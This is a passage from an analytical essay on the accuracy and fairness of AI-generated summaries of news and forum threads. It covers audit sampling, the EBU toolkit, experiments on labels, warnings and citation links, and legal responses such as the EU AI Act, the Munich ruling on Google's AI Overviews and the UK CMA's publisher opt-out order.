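where m is the number of claims checked per summary and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within summaries, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all claims in a summary are right or wrong together). An auditor can estimate ρ from a small trial. The table assumes ten claims per summary.

| Clustering (ρ) | Claims needed | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 753 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1,431 | 143 |
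| 0.3 | 2,786 | 279 |
| 1 | 7,530 | 753 |

Checking one random claim from each of 753 summaries would avoid the problem, but someone would have to read 753 sources, and the reading is likely to take most of the time. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), medical experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word patient note. At that pace, 143 summaries would take about 24 to 60 hours. An auditor should also use only one version of each thread's summary, since a site that rewrites its summary after every few replies may repeat the same mistake each time.

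A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for a rare group. If 5% of the claims concern comments by disabled residents, a sample of 753 would include only about 38 of them. Even if 7% of the claims about this group were wrong, the auditor would have about a 1 in 16 chance of finding no errors. To measure the group's error rate as precisely as the overall rate, the auditor would need a separate sample of similar size. When calculating the overall rate, the auditor would then have to weight the group's claims so that they count for only 5% of the total.

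To find out whether a summary ignored a group, an auditor has to sample the group's comments and look for each one in the summary. Sampling the summary's claims can't reveal the omission, because an omitted comment produces no claims.

### The broadcasters' toolkit

An auditor also has to decide what counts as a fault. The EBU and the BBC published a detailed list alongside their audit of four assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025). It sets four criteria for a good answer to a question about the news:

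- The facts and quotations are accurate.
- The answer gives the necessary context, including important viewpoints and how certain a claim is.
- Readers can tell opinion from fact and see whose opinion it is.
- Key claims have suitable sources that readers can check.

It then describes 38 kinds of failure in seven groups, with examples from the audit.

| Group | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
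| Accuracy | 8 | Perplexity described surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it |
| Direct quotations | 4 | ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky |
| Context | 3 | Copilot described the recovery of the *Bayesian*, a sunken yacht, without mentioning a diver's death that had delayed the work |
| Opinion and fact | 2 | Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact |
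| Editorializing | 1 | ChatGPT called Trump's methods "simplistic" and cited a Belgian broadcaster that hadn't used the word |
| Sourcing | 14 | Perplexity used a Dutch satirical site as a source on Elon Musk |
| Operation | 6 | Copilot refused to discuss a criminal case that was one of Norway's biggest news stories |

The list helps auditors look for faults that a simple comparison of claims can miss, such as outdated sources. It suits summaries of discussions less well. The entry on missing viewpoints covers false balance and false consensus, so it would apply to both of the original Mill Street summaries, but it gives no method for deciding how much weight a minority view deserves. One auditor might give two opponents out of eight a short clause while another gives them half the summary, and both could cite the same entry.

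The toolkit also treats a Reddit thread as a weak source. That is sensible when someone asks why eastern Germany votes for the far-right party AfD, but when the task is to summarize the thread, the auditor needs to know whether the summary represents the commenters fairly, not whether they are reliable. The definition of accuracy creates a similar difficulty because it covers both truth and faithfulness to the source. A summary that repeated a commenter's mistake would be faithful to the thread but untrue.

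*Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) reports interviews with 14 Wikipedia editors about what a summary of a dispute should contain. The editors read a real dispute, summarized it themselves and then assessed a generated summary. Besides topics, arguments and sources, they wanted usernames, how people had behaved, whether anyone had broken a rule, and how the dispute ended. Their answers show that a discussion has features that a news article lacks, and that insiders may need different summaries from passing readers. Some of these details would be wrong for a local news site, where few readers need to know which commenter was rude.

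An auditor of a forum could therefore add several failures to the toolkit's list, such as merging two commenters, misstating how many people are on each side, presenting an open dispute as settled, or mentioning a minority view without giving the reason for it.

### Labels and warnings

An AI label is among the easiest changes to make, and some laws require one. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested the effect of a label on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. All of them read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it.

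The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

The label had less effect on the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The study's estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 points with it. The effect may therefore have shrunk since 2024 as people have become used to AI.

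These results suggest that labels won't destroy trust, but they don't show that labels protect readers. A label that lowers trust in every summary by the same amount doesn't help readers tell good summaries from bad ones. A label that doesn't change opinions about a policy may also do little to counter a slanted account of that policy.

A warning that explains what might be wrong may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first saw a brief warning that AI can be told to persuade people and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a 95% range of 37% to 60%. They had no significant effect on trust in generative AI overall. Telling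 people which side the chatbot would take, in addition to the warning, made no significant difference.

A summary is shorter than a conversation, and summarizers usually aren't instructed to persuade, so the effect could be much smaller. The warning was accurate in these experiments, but above a fair summary it might make people discount information they should have believed. A more specific note, such as "This summary covers 20 of 400 comments," would avoid that problem and give readers information they could use.

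### Links at each claim

In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. People trusted answers with citations more than those without, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust further, but five citations raised trust no more than one did.

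The participants used their mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't, but checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people have more reason to check an answer they already doubt.

Links seem to help much more when the evidence is on the same screen. Kambhamettu and her colleagues displayed generated summaries of patient notes beside the notes. Moving the mouse over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people answered questions with and without these links.

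| Summaries | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Checked by experts | 75% | 90% (not significant) |

The links also made people significantly faster, both when the summary had errors (1.8 minutes per answer on average, compared with 2.9 without links) and when experts had checked it. The links didn't significantly change how confident people were in their answers, even though people without links usually answered wrong when the summary had an error.

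This is strong evidence that such links can help people who are looking for an answer, but weaker evidence about ordinary reading, because the researchers designed the questions so that people had to notice conflicts between the summary and the note. The links also need checking. Of the 159 that experts reviewed, 129 were completely correct, 18 had slight differences in meaning and 12 were wrong.

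The design might also help readers notice omissions, because they could hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary had used. With Summary A of the Mill Street thread, the two comments about the pharmacy would stay unmarked, so a reader could see at once that the summary had left them out. The experiment didn't test whether readers would notice such gaps, because its questions focused on what the summaries contained. On a thread with 400 comments, a reader would also need a way to jump to the unmarked ones.

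Citations can also reveal evidence gradually. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a system that lets readers open an excerpt from a cited source and then follow that excerpt's own citations without leaving the page. In a lab study, participants wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims with this system than with a tool for chatting with research papers, and with similar effort. However, they had been asked to improve a claim, so the result may not apply to people glancing at a news summary.

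Readers also have to believe the sources are real. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes summaries that cite what community members originally said. In an experiment, between 28% and 48% of participants initially suspected the responses were AI-generated, depending on the version they read. The researchers suggest that some people may have thought the citations were generated too. A link to a comment on a forum readers already use might be more convincing.

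### Showing the split and moving the summary

A summary can counter false balance by stating how opinion divides, but Govers and colleagues found that percentages strengthened conformity.

Which fault is worse depends on the reader. A council official who reads the thread to learn what residents think needs an accurate count, and some pressure to agree with the majority may do little harm. An undecided resident might benefit from reading the reasons before the count, or from seeing the count only after she has commented. In either case, "six of eight" is better than "75%" because it also shows how few people commented.

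Placing the summary lower on the page may reduce its influence, although in the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues it reduced only the summary's influence on attitudes. People who comment before they reach the summary might also repeat less of it than participants did in the experiments by Heseltine and colleagues.

When the summary is below the comments, readers have to face the thread without help. Peters and Ziegele cite research in which people overwhelmed by long discussions read only a few prominent or extreme comments, which can distort their idea of the debate. Someone who opens 400 comments on Mill Street may see the angriest ones and conclude that the town is bitterly divided. There is little risk of this with eight comments. A site could therefore put summaries below short threads and above long ones, though the length at which to switch would need testing.

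### Corrections, approval and an off switch

Google and Apple let users give feedback on the accuracy of their summaries. Meta does the same for its summaries of Facebook comments, according to Social Media Today. This feedback covers only the errors that readers notice.

Letting people correct a summary would directly help later readers. *SUMMIT* (2023) presents a tool for summarizing discussions among software developers. Users can create and update a summary at any point. Many participants hesitated to trust the software's summaries and wanted a way to moderate them. The researchers concluded that users must be able to correct a summary, but left open who should be allowed to.

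That question is difficult because the people who know a discussion best often have a stake in it. Letting writers approve summaries of their own articles or posts would protect the intended meaning, since they would probably notice a lost "may" or a reversed conclusion faster than anyone else. But they could also remove an embarrassing caveat or make a weak argument sound stronger. On Wikipedia, few editors would approve a mention of their own rule-breaking, although the editors Cho and colleagues interviewed wanted summaries to include such information.

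A thread has an additional problem because no one person wrote all of it. The pharmacist can confirm that a summary states his objection correctly, but he has no special authority over how much space it gets. A reasonable compromise would let contributors correct claims about what they wrote, checked against the original comments, and let a moderator decide the balance among them. The site could keep a public record of the changes. Requiring approval before publication would be slower, and a summary of breaking news could be out of date by the time everyone agreed.

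There is less evidence for author approval than for labels or links. None of the experiments above compared summaries that authors had approved with ones they hadn't. A site could test this by having independent raters check both versions against the source for flattery as well as errors.

An off switch is the simplest remedy for readers who don't want summaries. Turning summaries off can change what people read, since people in the Chrome extension experiment visited more sites when the extension hid Google's AI Overviews. But hardly any of them noticed the difference, so few people would probably look for a switch. The default setting is therefore likely to matter more than whether a switch exists.

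Letting readers turn off summaries also doesn't help the people whose words are summarized. The pharmacist can turn off summaries on his phone, but his neighbors will still read the software's version of his comment. A forum could let him exclude his comments from summaries, but if opponents of the plan used that option more often than supporters, the summary would make the plan look more popular than it is.

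## Laws, court rulings and professional codes

Most of these remedies are voluntary for operators. Since August 2026, however, European law has required a label on some generated text, and a German court has ruled on who is liable for a false summary.

### Labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Under part of it, anyone who uses an AI system to generate text for publication has to reveal that the text is artificial if it is meant to inform people about "matters of public interest". This requirement does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for complying with the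 law, reprints the full wording.

The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organization that decides whether and how to use the system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer doesn't need technical control of the software. A newspaper that installs another company's summarizer is therefore probably a deployer, while the journalists who use it on the newspaper's behalf are not. A website that only hosts text its users generated elsewhere is not a deployer either. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

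In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the Mill Street case, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision. The summary needs a label unless someone who knows the subject has reviewed its substance and checked the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough, and the exemption is lost if AI makes any substantive change after the editor's approval. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Automated summaries seldom include this information. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that news organizations can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

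The first three rows of the table follow the Commission's examples. The other three apply its definitions to products that the guidelines don't discuss.

| Generated text | Is a label required? |
|---|---|
| A newspaper's unchecked summary of its article on a council decision | Yes |
| The same summary after an editor has checked it and the publisher has taken responsibility | No |
| A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it | No |
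| A forum's summary of a public thread about a council plan, shown to every visitor | Probably |
| The same summary, written for one reader who clicks a button | Probably not |
| An AI Overview about the plan | Unclear |

Whether the law covers a forum's summaries may depend on a software setting. The law covers only published text, which the Commission defines as text that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read. If every visitor sees the same stored summary of the Mill Street thread, the site has published it. If the software writes a new summary for each reader who asks, the site can cite the chatbot example to argue that it hasn't published them. A summary written for one reader and then stored for everyone probably counts as published too.

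The Commission treats text that communicates opinions as informing the public. This seems to apply to a summary of a thread about a council plan, even though the site owner might argue that the summary only helps people find their way around the conversation. A thread about bread recipes is different because it isn't a matter of public interest. Most forums have both kinds, and labeling every summary would be easier than sorting the threads.

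The exemption is hard for a forum to use. A moderator would have to review every summary, and again each time the software rewrote it to include new replies. It is also unclear whether the moderator would have to check that the café's takings really rose, or only that the owner wrote that they did.

AI Overviews fall between the Commission's examples. Google generates an overview in response to one person's search, as a chatbot does, but may show much the same text to thousands of people who ask the same question. The Commission's definition of published text includes text that different people read one after another. Whether overviews count as published may matter little to readers, since Google already labels them.

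### Hidden marks and the meaning of a label

Article 50(2) separately requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated text so that software can detect it. The European Commission lists summaries among the outputs that need marking, but it excludes systems that only select or rank existing content. An extractive summary that copied five comments from supporters of a plan and none from opponents would therefore probably need no mark.

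Watermarking, which hides a mark in the text itself, is also often unreliable below 200 tokens (words or parts of words), according to the code of practice. Both of the original Mill Street summaries are far shorter. Suppliers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for suppliers but not the one for deployers. Several Greek and Lithuanian news sites signed the section for deployers. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

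Under the code, a label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The exemption still makes a label a weak sign of quality, because a publisher may omit it from a summary that an editor has checked. Readers can't rely on that sign, since a cautious publisher may label checked summaries too. The required review covers facts and sources but not completeness, so an editor could verify every sentence of Summary A, which leaves out the wheelchair user, and publish it without a label.

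### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A label does little to help a company that a summary has falsely accused. Two Munich publishers in that position relied on German law protecting a company's reputation, and on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I (2026)) ordered Google to stop making or spreading a list of claims about them.

In January, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", and these searches produced two damaging AI Overviews. One began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Together, they mentioned subscription traps, invoices for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place, and customers who paid but received no access to digital content. They then advised readers on what to do. The source listed first was a law firm's warning that didn't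 mention the publishers. The overviews had linked the publishers to companies with which, according to a sworn statement, they had no connection.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Google's overviews later changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court issued the order anyway, because Google hadn't given a binding promise and couldn't rule out that the old claims would return.

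The main dispute was over who was making the statements in the overviews. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically. The court found that the statements were Google's own because the overviews answered the question in new words, arranged the material under new headings and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had also chosen to offer the system, and only Google could influence how it worked.

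This distinguished the case from a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act against a page in its results only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Federal Court reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the page's author, and that a duty to check everything in advance could make search engines unworkable. The Munich court held that neither reason applies to overviews, because Google can compare its own text with the pages it used and people can search the web without overviews.

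Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers' front pages when a headline makes a complete claim on its own, since many people never read the article inside. Browsing records support the comparison by showing that users rarely open the sources of a search summary. The court added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

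If Google hadn't been responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the combined claim. The court accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but gave this less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the opinion and Google offered the feature mainly for business reasons.

Under the ruling, a summary can be unlawful even if it is faithful to its sources. Some of the complaints, such as the one about digital content, may have come from customer reviews. The court banned those claims too, because Google had restated them as facts in its own words and reviews by unknown users didn't prove them true. Attributing a complaint to a reviewer would at least make clear whose claim it is, though the order also forbids Google to spread these claims.

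The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant on sworn statements without a full trial, and it does not establish that Google is liable for every false overview. It awards no damages, but Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained.

Google said in a statement that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But the court pointed out that some of these claims were on none of the linked pages. By mid-June Google was set to appeal, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The ruling doesn't bind other German courts because it comes from a regional court.

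### The American position

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects a website from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A forum that displays a user's false comment is protected, and one that copies the comment into an extractive summary has a good case that it is too. But the protection doesn't cover information that a company helped to create. For abstractive summaries, American courts therefore face much the same question as the Munich court did.

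In May 2025, a Georgia court decided a case about a generated summary without settling that question. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong and he hadn't believed the claim. In the Munich case, the argument that users know to check did not help Google. The facts also differed, because ChatGPT's answer reached one skeptical journalist, while anyone who made the search could see Google's overviews.

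A closer parallel is the suit that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, brought against Google in 2025. The company alleged that an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.

### Keeping content out of AI Overviews

Publishers may object to a summary even when it is accurate, because it uses their work and can replace a visit to their site. On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also obliges Google to explain clearly how it uses that content. According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, Google must also attribute publishers' material in generated results with an easily spotted link and supply data on how users engage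 with it.

Publishers that opted out previously risked losing visibility in ordinary search results. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) bars Google from lowering a site's ranking for opting out. It gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers exclude single pages. Google had told the CMA that page-level control was feasible but would take nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. The CMA thought the new controls were unlikely to be a heavy burden, since Google had announced in March that it was already developing some.

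The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* uses "publisher" for anyone who makes content available on the web. A forum owner can therefore keep a discussion out of AI Overviews, but commenters get no separate choice.

Some publishers may never use the control. Tobitt (2026) writes in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out. A speaker at the trade event she covered told publishers it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried the control. The CMA expects that the right to opt out will strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google, but the reported threat would make opting out more expensive.

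A publisher that opts out alone also can't count on getting its readers back. Google can still answer the question from a competitor's article, so the publisher loses its link while the overview still satisfies many searchers. Opting out makes more sense for a publisher with exclusive reporting, or if many publishers do it together. Readers could be worse off if the most careful publishers opted out and Google replaced them with weaker sources, because the overviews might be just as faithful to their sources but less accurate.

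The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the same product in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse that use and still appear in Search. The British order covers refusal but doesn't set a price. Both cases concern the terms on which Google obtains its material, so neither would prevent poor summaries of articles whose publishers agree to their use.

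### Press codes and site policies

Professional codes go further than these laws on what a text may leave out. The Editors' Code of Practice, which the press regulator IPSO enforces for many British newspapers, forbids "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information", including headlines the article doesn't support. Newspapers must also correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence. The code applies to whatever a member publishes, so an editor can't blame the software for a misleading summary.

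An IPSO member newspaper would probably have broken the code if it had published "Steam Machine price revealed" above an article that gave no price. Google, which published that headline, doesn't belong to IPSO. The code could also apply to Summary A, because an accurate text can be misleading if it omits the main objection. But IPSO would have to decide whether this objection was important enough, and the code leaves newspapers free to take sides.

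Broadcasters want AI companies to accept similar obligations. In July 2026, at an event alongside United Nations talks in Geneva, the EBU called for "concrete, and enforceable accountability" for the accuracy of generated news. Luis Jiménez, who heads business development for its news service, complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences", as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The complaint is fair, but the EBU formally asked for the talks to recognize public broadcasters as a "trust anchor". This recognition would raise its members' status but would not require anyone to correct a summary.

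Forums and encyclopedias mostly regulate what their users post. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has banned chatbot-written answers since December 2022. Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. These signs include invented references and phrases addressed to the chatbot's user. Such rules protect a site from contributors who don't check their text, but they don't necessarily cover the site owner's own summarizer.

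### Whether the law should reach omissions

Summary A complies with nearly all of these rules. It satisfies the AI Act if it is labeled, it makes no false claim, and it could link to every comment it used. A reader may conclude that the plan harms nobody, but the summary never states this. LG München I refused to ban one claim that readers might have inferred from the overviews but that appeared in neither. Under German law, a hidden claim is unlawful only if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. Otherwise a speaker would have to foresee and rule out every possible conclusion.

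Liability for false statements could even encourage omissions. In the Munich case, Google had to show that the damaging claims were true, and customer reviews weren't enough. The safest summary of a hotel's reviews would then leave out accusations that the summarizer's operator can't verify, including true ones. TripAdvisor's summaries are already more positive than the reviews they condense. The ruling gives businesses valuable protection from false accusations, but it may also leave travelers with fewer warnings.

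Consumer law is the main exception. The European Commission notes that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. A shop that summarized reviews of its own heaters and left out repeated reports of fires would be in a weak legal position. This kind of rule works because it has a clear test: roughly, whether the buyer lacked information needed for the decision. A reader of the Mill Street thread may not be making any decision, so what she needed to know is much harder to establish.

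This lack of a test is the best reason not to regulate political summaries. The same summary can be fair if each view should get one sentence and unfair if each should get space in proportion to its supporters. A regulator that chose between these standards would be deciding how much attention a minority deserves. A government could then use the rule to promote its own supporters' views or make its critics less prominent. Newspapers choose which facts to include and emphasize, and freedom of the press would mean little if an official could overrule those choices.

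The Munich court's treatment of algorithmic opinions suggests that the argument from editorial freedom is weaker for Google than for a newspaper. A summarizer's operator often denies having an opinion, and one company's system may condense the work of hundreds of newspapers. Readers also can't protect themselves, because they seldom notice what a summary has left out. Some countries already regulate balance in news. British broadcasters have to present news with due impartiality, and the regulator Ofcom enforces this without prescribing how many seconds each party gets. But Ofcom supervises a limited number of licensed broadcasters and can watch the same program as everyone else, while no regulator could review millions of summaries that differ from one reader to the next.

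A more practical rule would regulate the process. It could require large operators to disclose how many texts a summary used and how the software chose them, keep logs, and let outsiders test whether some groups' views are omitted more often than others. Nobody would have to define a neutral summary, although auditors would still have to choose and defend a measure. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides part of the legal basis. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic discourse. A consistent bias across millions of search summaries could plausibly count as such a risk. The local news site that summarized the Mill Street thread would be far too small for those duties to apply.
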